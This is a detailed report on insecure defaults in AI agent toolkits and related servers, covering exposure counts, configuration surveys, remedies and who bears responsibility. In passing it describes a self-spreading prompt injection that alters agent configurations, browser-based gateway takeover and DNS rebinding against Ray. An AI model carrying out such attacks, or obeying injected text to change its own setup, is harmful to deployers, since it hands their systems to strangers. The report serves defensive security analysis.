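Using a loopback address did not always protect a gateway. Li and colleagues trace several of OpenClaw's early flaws to its assumption that every connection from the same machine was legitimate. One of these flaws, CVE-2026-25253, let a malicious web page use a visitor's browser to take over a gateway on the visitor's computer. A proxy, which forwards web traffic to another program, can cause a similar problem by making a stranger's request look local. The gateway no longer treats such a request as local if it detects that a proxy forwarded it.

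### How many OpenClaw servers are exposed?

Despite these defaults, scanners have found large numbers of OpenClaw servers on the public internet. Censys counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026. In February the security company SecurityScorecard reported 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's count was over 135,000 by 12 February, a sharp jump from figures reported the same day, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). Li and colleagues cite public reports of more than 500,000 by late March.

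The count tripled within a day, which is more likely to reflect a scan in progress or a new way of counting than 95,000 new servers. Even the earlier figure included repeats, since its 40,214 instances had only 28,663 different IP addresses.

The largest count is also hard to reconcile with the project's own data. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenClaw's telemetry, the usage data that the software sends back, for more than 40,000 active instances in April. A server must be running to answer a scan, so half a million exposed servers can't fit into a total near 40,000. Both figures are probably wrong as totals. The telemetry may cover only a small share of users, and the scans may have counted many decoys, duplicates and servers that had since shut down.

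None of this shows how many of the servers lacked a login. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". A matching title shows that a stranger can reach the control page, but not that they can use it. Before anyone signs in, OpenClaw's current control page can display a label the operator chose, so at least part of the page loads for every visitor. The search would also miss any server whose page already used the new name, OpenClaw.

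Li and colleagues write that the gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 "in many deployment configurations". This doesn't contradict the documentation, because it describes the configurations deployers ended up with, not the software's default.

### What OpenClaw users put in their configuration files

Configuration files contain settings that a scan can't detect. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every `openclaw.json` file that GitHub's public search returned. They found 104 files in 88 repositories, and 82 files remained after they removed duplicates and files their program couldn't read. The table shows how many had each protection.

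| Files | Number | Gateway login | Limits on commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readable files | 82 | 51 | 3 | 0 |
| Users' backups | 36 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The missing sandbox matters because OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped a prompt injection attack that spreads from agent to agent. Researchers tested the attack on an unmodified OpenClaw release from March 2026 with four models. It succeeded about 65% of the time without protection and never with the sandbox on.

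Limits on shell commands prevented the attack's commands from running, but the attack could still alter the agent's configuration and spread to others. The sandbox prevented that too, because it runs the agent's tools in a temporary container, and changes made there never reach the real files. A gateway login doesn't help against this attack or other prompt injections.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators protect the wrong boundary, because they had "demonstrably attended to security" by setting up a login but neglected the sandbox. A simpler explanation is that operators kept the defaults. OpenClaw's set-up wizard now generates a login token by default, while the sandbox is optional. If the wizard already did so in the spring, the 29 backups with a login may belong to people who made no security decisions, but kept the token the wizard generated and never looked for the sandbox.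 If so, the survey is some of the better evidence that defaults carry over into real use, because it compares two protections within the same files.

Only 14 of the survey's files came from active deployments. None of the 14 configured a sandbox, but that is compatible with a true sandboxing rate as high as 23%. Two configured a login, but the other 12 deployments may have required one too, because a deployer can keep the password outside the file and the gateway requires a login by default. People who publish their configuration on GitHub may also differ from other deployers.

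The finding of no sandboxes may be partly wrong. The researchers looked for a setting named `tools.sandbox`, but OpenClaw's current documentation lists its Docker sandbox settings under `agents.defaults.sandbox`. If the versions in use in April already used the second name, the survey could have missed some sandboxes. Searching the same 82 files for that name would be a quick way to check.

Some deployers clearly made their own decisions. Zhang and colleagues found 14 complaints on GitHub about OpenClaw's approval system. One came from an operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then chose weaker protection. A scan would put that operator's server in the same category as one whose owner didn't know the approval system existed.

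### Permissions in coding-agent setups

*Scanning the Harness*, a September 2026 study by Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at Red Hat, examined a much larger collection of files, taken from 2,660 coding agent setups in public GitHub repositories. A setup contains several kinds of files that configure an agent, such as instructions, permissions and a list of MCP servers. The researchers found a security exposure in 409 setups (15.4%). The similarity to Microsoft's 15% is a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things.

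These two lines illustrate the main problems:

```
npx -y @scope/server
Bash(python:*)
```

The first line downloads and starts an MCP server without naming a version. If an attacker takes over the package, a later installation can run the attacker's code even though the configuration hasn't changed. Such lines appeared in 260 setups, which is 9.8% of the total and 24.5% of the 1,063 setups that had any MCP configuration.

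The second line lets the agent run any Python program without asking. Permissions this broad appeared in 67 setups (2.5%), and 101 setups had skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) that approved similarly broad tools in advance. Some setups had more than one of these problems.

The researchers first counted permission entries that allowed every use of `find`, a command for locating files, because `find` can also run other programs. They removed 62 findings after learning that, even with such an entry, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve using `find` to run them. Both their scanner and the separate program they used to check it had the same error.

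Kapner and colleagues measured what the files request but didn't observe what happened on anyone's machine. A sandbox or a company policy might make a broad permission harmless. Their search also favoured repositories whose owners advertise their agent setups. They didn't trace where the lines came from, so an unpinned package could be the developer's own shorthand or an exact copy of the official installation instructions.

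Developers usually have to write a broad permission into the file, whereas a login can be missing by default. Claude Code asks before it runs most commands, so `Bash(python:*)` weakens a safer default. The 2.5% is therefore evidence about developers' choices and the examples they copy. It doesn't measure how many people would leave an unsafe default unchanged.

### Dividing 10,000 exposed servers by cause

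Suppose a scan finds 10,000 servers running the same toolkit, all of which strangers can reach without logging in. Each server's deployer may have kept an unsafe default, copied an official example that overrides a safe default, or changed the settings independently. The table shows two hypothetical breakdowns of the 10,000 servers by cause.

| How the server became open | First division | Second division | Share that safer materials would have kept closed |
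|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged default | 7,000 | 500 | 70% |
| Documented override | 2,000 | 2,500 | 50% |
| Deployer's own choice | 1,000 | 7,000 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | |

The last column, also invented, is needed because some people who kept an unsafe default would have opened the server anyway. In the first division, a safe default would have prevented 7,000 × 0.7 = 4,900 open servers. In the second, it would have prevented 500 × 0.7 = 350. The scan finds 10,000 open servers in both cases, although the unsafe default caused fourteen times as many of them in the first.

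The maintainer's priorities would differ too. Correcting the official example would have prevented 1,000 open servers in the first division and 1,250 in the second. In the second case, a maintainer should therefore start with the example, but expect most of the exposed servers to remain exposed regardless of the documentation.

A raw count also leaves out the servers that scans can't detect. If a toolkit has an unsafe default and 10,000 deployers, half of whom expose their servers, a scan would find 5,000 open servers. If another has a safe default and a million deployers, 1% of whom expose theirs, the scan would find 10,000, so the toolkit with the better default would look twice as bad. Something like this may have happened with OpenClaw, which had a loopback default and grew extremely fast.

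The real cases fill in only parts of the table. Attackers exploited Mage AI's old chart, so some of its deployers must have kept an unsafe default. PraisonAI's sample file was a documented override, but the probes that followed PraisonAI's advisory don't show how many people had used the file. For Ollama, if Hammouchi and Lenzini are right about the address, nearly all exposed servers belong in the second or third row, but the available scans can't distinguish between the two.

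Better measurements could separate them. A scan could record details that point to an official file, such as an unusual service name or a sample password, though researchers shouldn't log in to strangers' servers to test a password. They could also ask a random sample of deployers how they installed the software. When a maintainer changes a default, as Langflow's did in October 2026, researchers could compare servers deployed before and after the change.

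## Changing the default: remedies, their costs and proposed norms

A maintainer who wants fewer exposed deployments has several options, from adding a sentence to the documentation to deleting the dangerous feature. The table starts with the option that leaves the most work to the deployer.

| Remedy | What the deployer must do to be safe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the documentation | Find it, read it and change the setting | AWS's warning about AgentCore's default roles |
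| Warning at start-up | Notice it and change the setting | The modified PyCrypto library |
| Option whose name states the danger | Decide not to use it | LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` |
| Safe default with an opt-out | Leave it alone | n8n 2.0 |
| Refusal to start in an unsafe combination | Fix the error | OpenClaw's gateway |
| Removal of the feature | Nothing, or find a replacement | Empty passwords in Adminer |

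### Notes, warnings, refusals and removals

Warnings in documentation take little effort to add, but their effect is hard to measure. In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) scanned the public internet on 3 June 2021 for 18 programs that are dangerous to expose without a login, and found 4,221 open servers. Nomad, which manages clusters of machines, had a prominent notice that it "is not secure-by-default", yet 729 of the 1,231 public Nomad servers were open. GoCD, a tool for building and releasing software, also came without a login, and its documentation told new users to change this early on. Only 36 of its 587 public servers were open. Neither figure isolates the effect of the documentation, because the scan misses anyone who read the warning and kept their server private.

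The PyCrypto experiment, in which most warnings led participants to secure their code, is better evidence that warnings work. But those participants were looking at a terminal. When a container starts in the background on a rented server, the warning goes into a log that the deployer may never open.

A refusal to start is harder to miss. OpenClaw's gateway won't listen beyond the loopback address without authentication, so anyone who wants a public address has to set up authentication first. RavenDB's *Why are so Many NoSQL Databases Getting Hacked?* describes a weaker safeguard in the company's database. When a deployer moves the database to an external network, the software prompts them to change the security settings or confirm that their current protection is enough, and a deployer in a hurry can simply confirm.

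Adminer, a web page for managing databases, stopped accepting empty passwords altogether in 2018. In the 2021 scan, three of its 6,621 public servers were open (0.05%). phpMyAdmin, a similar program, rejects empty passwords unless the deployer allows them, and 396 of its 184,968 servers were open (0.2%). Both rates are so low that removing the option to allow empty passwords seems to have added little protection beyond a safe default.

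### LangChain and AutoGen: where generated code runs

Early versions of LangChain treated running model-written code as an ordinary feature. Miggo's *CVE-2023-38860* describes three problematic components: `PALChain` ran Python that the model wrote, `SQLDatabaseChain` sent the model's queries straight to a database, and `load_prompt` could execute a Python file while loading a prompt.

In July 2023 LangChain moved every component that had raised a CVE into a separate package, `langchain_experimental` (LangChain, 2023). The components were no safer, but developers who installed only the main package no longer got them, and those who installed the new one had some warning from its name.

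The next step was to require an explicit opt-in. Several agents in the experimental package use a Python interpreter, including one that answers questions about a table of data, and a developer might not realise this. Since June 2024, these agents have raised an error unless the developer passes `allow_dangerous_code=True`. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) treats the lack of this opt-in in earlier versions as a flaw in its own right, with a severity of 7.8.

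LangChain's developers didn't always regard these changes as security fixes. Yurtsev (2024), in *Remove Python REPL from community*, took the interpreter out of another LangChain package to satisfy security policies that reject any code containing `exec`, Python's command for running text as code. Yurtsev wrote that the interpreter was not "an actual security risk", since it behaved as expected. An interpreter that runs Python is working correctly, but connecting it to a model that reads strangers' text is dangerous.

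LangChain no longer maintains most of this code. In December 2025, LangChain (2025) still warned that parts of its experimental package could be dangerous outside a sandbox. By June 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *langchain-ai/langchain-experimental* listed the package's repository as archived and no longer maintained. LangChain also archived its own sandbox in January 2026. It now recommends separate sandbox services or model providers' code-execution tools.

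AutoGen, Microsoft's library for agents that work together, changed its default for running generated code. Earlier versions could run the code directly on the developer's machine. From version 0.2.8, released in January 2024, AutoGen ran it in a Docker container by default and stopped with an error if Docker wasn't available. Developers could turn this off with `use_docker=False`. A code reviewer would probably question `allow_dangerous_code=True` but could mistake `use_docker=False` for a matter of convenience.

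In AutoGen 0.4, the 2025 redesign, developers choose between a Docker executor and a local one when they create a code-running agent. Microsoft has since introduced a successor, Agent Framework, and directs new users to it.

### n8n 2.0

n8n, a visual tool for building automated workflows and agents, tightened many defaults at once in version 2.0, released in December 2025. n8n gave the theme of the release as "secure by default".

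n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* lists the new settings. Code that users write inside a workflow now runs in a separate "task runner" and can't read the server's environment variables, where deployers often keep their keys. The nodes (steps in a workflow) that read and write files can reach only one folder. The Execute Command node, which runs shell commands, is off by default. So is a node that starts a workflow when a local file changes.

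Disabling the Execute Command node by default reversed the n8n maintainers' earlier position. Snyk's *n8n@2.0.0 vulnerabilities* quotes a memo in which they kept the node's behaviour unchanged and recommended that deployers disable it if they didn't need it. Snyk still listed the problem for version 2.0.0, with no fixed version, but noted that an attacker could exploit it only if the node was enabled. Maintainers who fix a default may therefore get no credit for it in a vulnerability database.

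Each of these settings has an opt-out. For example, `N8N_RUNNERS_INSECURE_MODE=true` turns off the task runner's protections, which n8n discourages in production. The new defaults also aren't the strictest available. For additional security, n8n suggests running the task runner in "external" mode, with a separate Docker image.

n8n 2.0 also dropped the `--tunnel` option, which gave a development server a public address. The documentation lists this as a configuration change, not a security one, and suggests three outside services that do the same job. A developer who wants a public address can still get one, and n8n now has less influence over how.

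### MongoDB's move to the loopback address

The database MongoDB used to listen on every network interface without requiring a login. According to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a user, Roman Shtylman, reported the problem with the listening address in February 2012.

MongoDB changed the default in two stages. From version 2.6, released in 2014, the official packages for the main families of Linux listened only on the loopback address. MongoDB says all other builds kept the old default until version 3.6, at the end of 2017. The second stage, described in MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default*, also added an option, `--bind_ip_all`, for deployers who wanted the old behaviour, and a start-up message explaining why other machines couldn't connect and how to change this. The message should have saved some deployers a search for the cause.

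Researchers counted MongoDB servers before, between and after these changes, but they didn't all count the same thing.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Over 40,000 | Unprotected databases |
| July 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | Databases without a login |
| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | Databases without a login |
| January 2017 | About 56,000 | Servers found, half of them held to ransom |
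| July 2020 | 22,900 | Databases with a ransom note, about 47% of those online |
| January 2026 | 3,100 | Fully open servers, out of more than 200,000 |

The first stage had no obvious effect on these counts. *SoK* (2016), a review of protocol design that gives the February 2015 figure, notes that MongoDB's documentation then had a major update. The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem either, since Shodan's count rose between July and December 2015.

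Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reports the five most common versions among the open databases. Three were 2.4 releases with the old default, on a total of 7,038 servers. The other two, on a total of 4,266 servers, were from the 3.0 series, whose official Linux packages had the safe default. Shodan suspects that some deployers had upgraded the software but kept their old configuration files.

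Attackers then began wiping open databases and demanding payment to return the data, which they often hadn't kept. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) gives the count for January 2017. By the time a second wave hit 26,000 servers that September (ITPro, *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware*, 2017), MongoDB had already announced the 3.6 change.

The second stage took years to show up in the counts, if it did at all. *Hacker ransoms 23k MongoDB databases and threatens to contact GDPR authorities* (Dissent, 2020) reports an attack in July 2020, two and a half years after version 3.6, which implies that at least 47% of the MongoDB databases online were still open. *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* (Morag, 2026) found that only about 1.5% were open by January 2026.

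The default was only one of several things that changed while the number of open databases fell from at least 22,900 to 3,100. The attacks probably took many open servers offline, and news of them gave other deployers a reason to add a password. The number of visible MongoDB servers also roughly quadrupled between the last two counts, which suggests the scans covered different populations. Neither count is broken down by version, so we can't tell whether the remaining open servers are old installations or new ones whose deployers overrode the default.

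Some open MongoDB databases are probably new. Morag searched Docker Hub, a public library of container images, for a line that makes MongoDB listen on every network interface, and found it in 763 images. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. A deployer who runs one of these images and publishes its port gets an open database, whatever MongoDB's own default is.

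MongoDB had also changed only the default address it listened on. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a study from 2020, found that most NoSQL databases still granted access without a login by default. Anyone who opened such a database to another machine had to remember to turn the login on.

### Jupyter Notebook and its neighbours

Jupyter Notebook, a browser-based programming environment, is a better test because Karl and colleagues could identify the version on many servers. In December 2016, version 4.3 began generating a random password during installation. In June 2021, 313 of the 9,549 public servers (3.3%) were open.

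The researchers call the change "effective, but slow". Very old versions made up less than 5% of all notebooks but 80% of the open ones. By those figures, at least half of the very old notebooks were open, compared with under 1% of the rest.

But the same paper also reports that most of the open notebooks ran releases from slightly after the change, which already required a password by default. Both statements can be true only if "very old" includes those releases. In that case, many of the notebooks were open because their users had turned the password off, and the new default deserves less credit. The researchers found many complaints from people who suddenly couldn't open notebooks they had used for years. A Stack Overflow question about this had more than 80,000 views, and its accepted answer explained how to remove the password but called doing so "very unsafe".

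Programs that never added a default login had a larger share of open servers, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison. Hadoop, which spreads data processing over a cluster, had 556 open servers out of 923 (60.2%), distributed fairly evenly across old and new releases. Zeppelin, a closer match for Jupyter because both are notebooks, also lacked a default login, but only 7.9% of its servers were open. For JupyterLab, which required a password by default, the share was 3.9%. Judging by the notebooks alone, a default login roughly halves the share of open servers, and a few per cent of deployers remove it anyway.

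The scan also shows that a better default reaches existing servers slowly. Karl and colleagues checked the 4,221 open servers every three hours for four weeks, and more than half were still open at the end. Another 1,823 had become unreachable, and only 139 had stayed online and been secured. Only 101 received a new version of the software in that time, so a safer default in the latest release could have reached at most 2.4% of the servers.

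### Measuring Langflow's change

Langflow's maintainers turned automatic login off by default on 22 October 2026. The change is recent enough that researchers could still run the same kind of study, scanning for Langflow servers every month, recording each server's version and checking whether it can be accessed without credentials.

The check is ethically awkward. Karl and colleagues sent only requests that changed nothing on the server. The obvious test for Langflow is to request an automatic-login token, but a server that grants the request gives the researcher superuser rights. Researchers would have to record only whether they received a token and then discard it, and an ethics board might still object.

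New servers should be counted separately from upgraded ones. Comparing new servers from before and after the release would measure the effect on people starting out. The upgraded servers would show how many deployers had kept `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=true`, and the servers still running old versions would show how long the previous default remains in use. Some servers that look new will have settings carried over from old ones, because Langflow 1.13 includes a guided workflow that moves users, flows and settings to a new server.

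IBM's October bulletin may have frightened some deployers into closing their servers soon after the release. A second toolkit whose default didn't change would help to separate general trends from the new default:

effect = change in Langflow's open share − change in the other toolkit's open share

Suppose the open share of new Langflow servers fell from 70% to 20%, while the other toolkit's fell from 60% to 50%. The researchers would attribute 40 points of Langflow's 50-point drop to the new default. That would still be an overestimate if the bulletin alarmed only Langflow's users, so the researchers should also check whether servers still on version 1.12 were closing at the same time.

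### What safer defaults cost

The first drawback of a safer default is that a developer's first run may fail. AutoGen 0.2.8 gave developers without Docker an error instead of a working agent. Some of them probably moved on to another library, as the researchers feared Keyczar's frustrated users would. A quick start without a login is also good marketing. Karl and colleagues found that some projects' websites presented the missing login as a feature.

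Upgrades can also break things that people rely on. In a forum thread titled *Execute Command Node has removed*, an n8n user who processed video with the node wrote that its absence was blocking several automations. Another user replied with the relevant passage from the release notes and said it had worked for them.

A second user, in *Unable to re-enable Execute Command node in n8n 2.0*, set a variable called `N8N_NODES_INCLUDE`, but the node stayed disabled. The variable given in n8n's breaking changes is `NODES_EXCLUDE`, which holds the list of disabled nodes, so the deployer has to enable a node by removing it from that list. A frustrated user will probably paste the documentation's first example, `NODES_EXCLUDE="[]"`, unchanged, which empties the list and enables both risky nodes even if they need only one.

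The Jupyter and n8n cases suggest that maintainers should write the instructions for regaining access as carefully as they write the new default. If the official instructions don't include a safe method, users will find an unsafe one on a forum. Langflow's maintainers did publish recovery steps with version 1.13, although the steps are long.

Approval prompts take up time every day, whereas an upgrade locks people out only once. The OpenClaw operator whom Zhang and colleagues mention spent about two hours of a working week on them. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how many operators give up on approvals. The prompts also gave less protection than they appeared to. Another user found that choosing "Always Allow" for `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the user's name, also approved the shell itself, which can run anything.

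A sandbox takes some effort to set up but doesn't interrupt anyone afterwards. People are therefore likely to keep a default sandbox or short list of tools longer than a default approval prompt for every command. Approval prompts are more useful for rare actions with serious consequences, such as deleting data or issuing a refund.

### What the norms ask of toolkit makers

None of the following norms is legally binding by itself. They differ mainly in whether they are meant for software makers or for the people who run the software.

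The oldest proposed norm comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed design principles for secure systems. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to detect, because a legitimate user soon complains about a missing permission, whereas people may not notice a missing prohibition while the system keeps working. n8n's list of disabled nodes fails this standard, because any dangerous node added later will be on unless the maintainers remember to list it.

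Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy to use, so that people would routinely apply it correctly. Two hours of approvals a week would not meet that standard.

The *Secure by Design* guidance, which the US agency CISA first published in 2023 with partner agencies in other countries, is the most demanding for toolkit makers. It calls on manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, turn on important protections by default and stop shipping default passwords. It also proposes to replace the "hardening guide", which tells customers how to make a product safe, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of turning off each protection. Langflow's old warning about automatic login belonged in a hardening guide, while n8n's list of opt-outs is close to a loosening guide. However, the guidance is about products, so a maintainer could ship a safe default,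 publish a sample file that overrides it and still claim to comply.

The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification require ("must") a local server that communicates over the web to check which website a browser's request comes from. They recommend ("should") that the server listen only on the loopback address and authenticate every connection. These rules apply directly to toolkit makers who write MCP servers.

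OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes "excessive agency". OWASP advises application builders to use fewer tools and narrower permissions, and to require human approval for high-impact actions. Its deliberately insecure samples show how misconfigured toolkits lead to risks on that list, but they don't set a standard for what a toolkit should ship.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, also written for builders and operators, recommends starting a role with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. It also recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes and a permission boundary that caps what the role can ever do. The page lists broad policies assigned "for convenience" as a common mistake and rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high. AgentCore's starter toolkit assigned similarly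 broad policies on the deployer's behalf. AWS also recommends a tool that drafts a narrower policy from the actions an agent has taken, but this helps only after the agent has been running with its original role.

By 2026, governments had begun to publish guidance specifically on agents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January of that year, is mainly for organisations that deploy them. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, and deciding when a person must approve an action. A deployer who follows it would have to undo most lines of the invented quickstart, which a maker following CISA's guidance would never have published.

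### The quickstart, rewritten

The version below does the same job, sorting bug reports, and is safe to run unchanged.

```yaml
services:
  agent:
    image: example/agent-server
    ports: ["127.0.0.1:8080:8080"]
    environment:
      AUTH_ENABLED: "true"
      TOOLS: "read_issues,label_issues"
      CODE_RUNNER: "off"
      MODEL_API_KEY: "${MODEL_API_KEY}"
      GITHUB_TOKEN: "${GITHUB_TOKEN}"
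      APPROVAL: "ask"
      NO_APPROVAL_FOR: "read_issues,label_issues"
```

The agent now accepts connections only from the developer's machine. It also requires a password, which the server generates at first start and prints in the terminal. The password is necessary even on the loopback address, because a program inside a container can't detect which of the host's addresses Docker has published it on. The server can't check whether it is public and refuse to start only then, so it has to require the login every time.

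Two narrow tools replace the shell and the Python runner. Since the agent can't run code, this example doesn't need a sandbox. Both tools work without approval, so the developer sees no prompts in normal use. If the developer later adds a tool, the agent needs approval to use it.

The file is one line longer, and the command is still `docker compose up`. The developer also has to create a GitHub token that covers a single repository, can access only its issues and expires after a set time, then paste the generated password into the browser. Together these steps should take a few minutes. Sharing the agent with a colleague in another city also requires an SSH tunnel or a web server with encryption in front of the agent.

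The maintainer has more to do than the developer, including writing the two tools, generating the password and providing a safe way to reset it. The agent is also less impressive, because it can't run code to reproduce a bug. A developer who wants it to do so has to add a code-execution tool and set up a sandbox.

Anyone who can file a bug report can still try to mislead this agent. If the labelling tool accepts only the repository's existing labels, they are unlikely to do more than cause a wrong label and a slightly higher bill.

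## Who is responsible: the positions and their arguments

Toolkit makers, security researchers and platform suppliers disagree about whether maintainers are responsible for publishing safe quickstarts or deployers are responsible for correcting unsafe ones.

### Makers who leave the hardening to deployers

AWS and Unit 42 agree on the facts about AgentCore's generated roles. In a statement that Unit 42 published, AWS's security team conceded that the roles have "a flat permission structure" that doesn't follow least privilege. AWS held "anyone using the toolkit" responsible for understanding this and keeping the roles out of production.

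LangChain's security policy also leaves the work of securing an agent to deployers. It tells them to limit the agent's permissions and to assume the agent may use a credential in any way those permissions allow. If a database login allows deletion, for example, they should assume the agent may delete data. Only the deployer can follow this advice, because LangChain's maintainers don't know what is in the database.

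LangChain's current rules for vulnerability reports are more contentious. They cover flaws in a project's default behaviour and in configurations developers commonly use. They exclude prompt injection by itself, faults in the developer's own code, and problems that appear only after someone relaxes a secure default. They also exclude archived repositories, templates, examples and starter projects.

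If PraisonAI had used these rules, its missing login would probably have counted as a vulnerability, but the sample file that opened the server to the network would not. That seems backwards, since developers are most likely to trust the official example. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly calls the project's sample servers "educational examples" and doesn't accept vulnerability reports about them.

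Open-source licences go further and disclaim all responsibility. The MIT licence, which LangChain uses, supplies the software "as is", without any warranty. Ray's Apache licence also makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the software suits their purpose. Careful and careless toolkits can use the same licence wording, so it can't help decide who should have prevented a particular intrusion.

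### Researchers who blame the default

Under CISA's secure-by-design guidance, manufacturers are responsible for security, and several researchers apply the same reasoning to agent toolkits. Metula (2026), a security consultant, responded to AWS's new warning with "That is the fix. Documentation." Metula reports seeing such mistakes constantly at clients and attributes them to tools whose defaults look ready to use. Metula is only one consultant and sells security testing, but the account fits the experiments in which developers used the first thing that worked.

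Hammouchi and Lenzini write that public exposure is "not simply carelessness" but the predictable result of leaving operators to secure the network themselves.

### Dividing the work by layer

Cloud providers have long divided responsibility for security with their customers. The provider usually secures its buildings, machines and core services, and the customer secures whatever it configures on top. LangChain has applied the same idea to prompts that developers download from its LangSmith service. According to an advisory that DepScope reproduces, LangChain's software guards against public prompts from other accounts, while each organisation must review its own prompts and protect its own keys.

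Ray's documentation describes a similar division, in which developers decide which applications need to be kept apart and "platform providers" supply the isolation. Red Hat has accepted the provider's role for customers of OpenShift AI, its platform for AI workloads, and version 3.0 applies a protective network policy to Ray clusters by default.

Dividing responsibility by layer works well when someone is there to take on each layer. A developer who starts Ray on a rented server has no platform provider, and may not realise that the documentation assigns them the provider's responsibilities too. AgentCore shows another weakness, in that the broad IAM role counted as the customer's responsibility because it was in their account, even though AWS's program had written it.

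Responsibility can also shift when a specification changes. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 MCP specification moved enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. A deployer who upgrades without studying the changes may take on duties they don't know about.

### What a CVE decides

Security teams use CVE entries to decide what to fix, so issuing a CVE also gives them work. The insecure defaults in PraisonAI and Langflow received CVEs, from which deployers could learn that the product had a fault and which version repaired it. For AgentCore's roles, AWS changed only the documentation, so its customers had no fixed version to install and had to learn about the roles from something other than a CVE.

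Microsoft describes exploitable misconfigurations as choices made by users, but it reported Mage AI's unsafe Helm chart to the maintainers, who then turned authentication on by default. The maintainers could fix the problem for everyone because they had chosen the original default.

### Ray's missing login

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns Ray, a cluster-computing system started at the University of California, Berkeley, and developed further by the company Anyscale. Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard can submit code, called a "job", for the cluster to run. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered in August 2023 that the job interface required no login, and attackers were exploiting this by September.

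The CVE entry for the missing login, one of five for Ray, appeared on 28 November 2023. Anyscale published *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) two days later. It had fixed the other four problems but wrote that the missing login was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug".

Anyscale gave two reasons for leaving a built-in login out of Ray. The first was that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so its security boundary has to be outside the cluster, and someone already inside gains nothing by bypassing a check. Anyscale also feared that a login would create a "facade of security" and lead users to neglect their network security. It still promised to add one, because "reasonable minds can differ".

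MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is tagged "disputed" and includes Anyscale's position, while CISA added a severity score of 9.8. A company that used Ray therefore had an official entry for a critical flaw, a vendor that denied it was one, and no version that fixed it.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets and data, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. TechTarget reported that Anyscale called the missing login "a long-standing design decision". Neil Carpenter of Orca Security replied, in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, that software without a login could at least block connections from outside its own part of the network by default.

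*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which was under way by November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. The attackers sent jobs to many addresses. Each job made the machine contact a server the attackers controlled, so they could see which machines had run it. They then used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They used only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, and shut down other criminals' mining programs.

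Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The total includes decoys, and they confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. They blame the vulnerability's disputed status for giving attackers more time. The lack of a fix probably mattered more than the disputed status, though both stemmed from Anyscale's view that nothing needed fixing.

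### Ray's second CVE and the new default

Three days after Oligo's report, Anyscale announced a login based on a shared token. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that it would ship as "an opt-out". But version 2.52.0, released on 26 November, left it off unless the deployer set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. Someone who read only the announcement could have believed an open cluster was protected.

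The security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE for this default the next day. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates it 9.3 and classes it as CWE-1188, the category for insecure defaults. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the entry was rejected on 2 December, less than a week after it was issued, at MITRE's request, because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". A second reason was added to the notice a week later, that the entry conflicted with the disputed one from 2023.

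Anyscale's argument about trusted networks became harder to sustain in 2026. On 17 August, CISA added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to address it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that the flaw let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's laptop. The attack used DNS rebinding, in which the attacker changes their web address to point to the visitor's own machine, so the browser lets the page's script send requests to programs there. Ray tried to block browser requests by checking for the word "Mozilla" in a header that browsers send, but Firefox and Safari let a script change that header.

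The attack came through the browser of someone inside the trusted boundary, whose only mistake was to visit a malicious page. The victims had not put Ray on the internet. Version 2.52.0 had fixed the flaw, but Saglam also recommended the token as "a direct and effective control" against this kind of attack. In 2023, Anyscale had worried that such a login would mislead people.

By mid-November 2026, Ray's documentation described a two-step change of default. Version 2.59 requires a token by default for clusters that a script starts on the developer's own machine, but `ray start --head` only prints a warning if it finds no token and still starts a cluster without a login. Version 2.61 extends the token to every cluster. According to Ray's development documentation for that version, `ray start --head` stops with an error if there is no token, and a deployer who wants an open cluster has to set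 `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on every machine.

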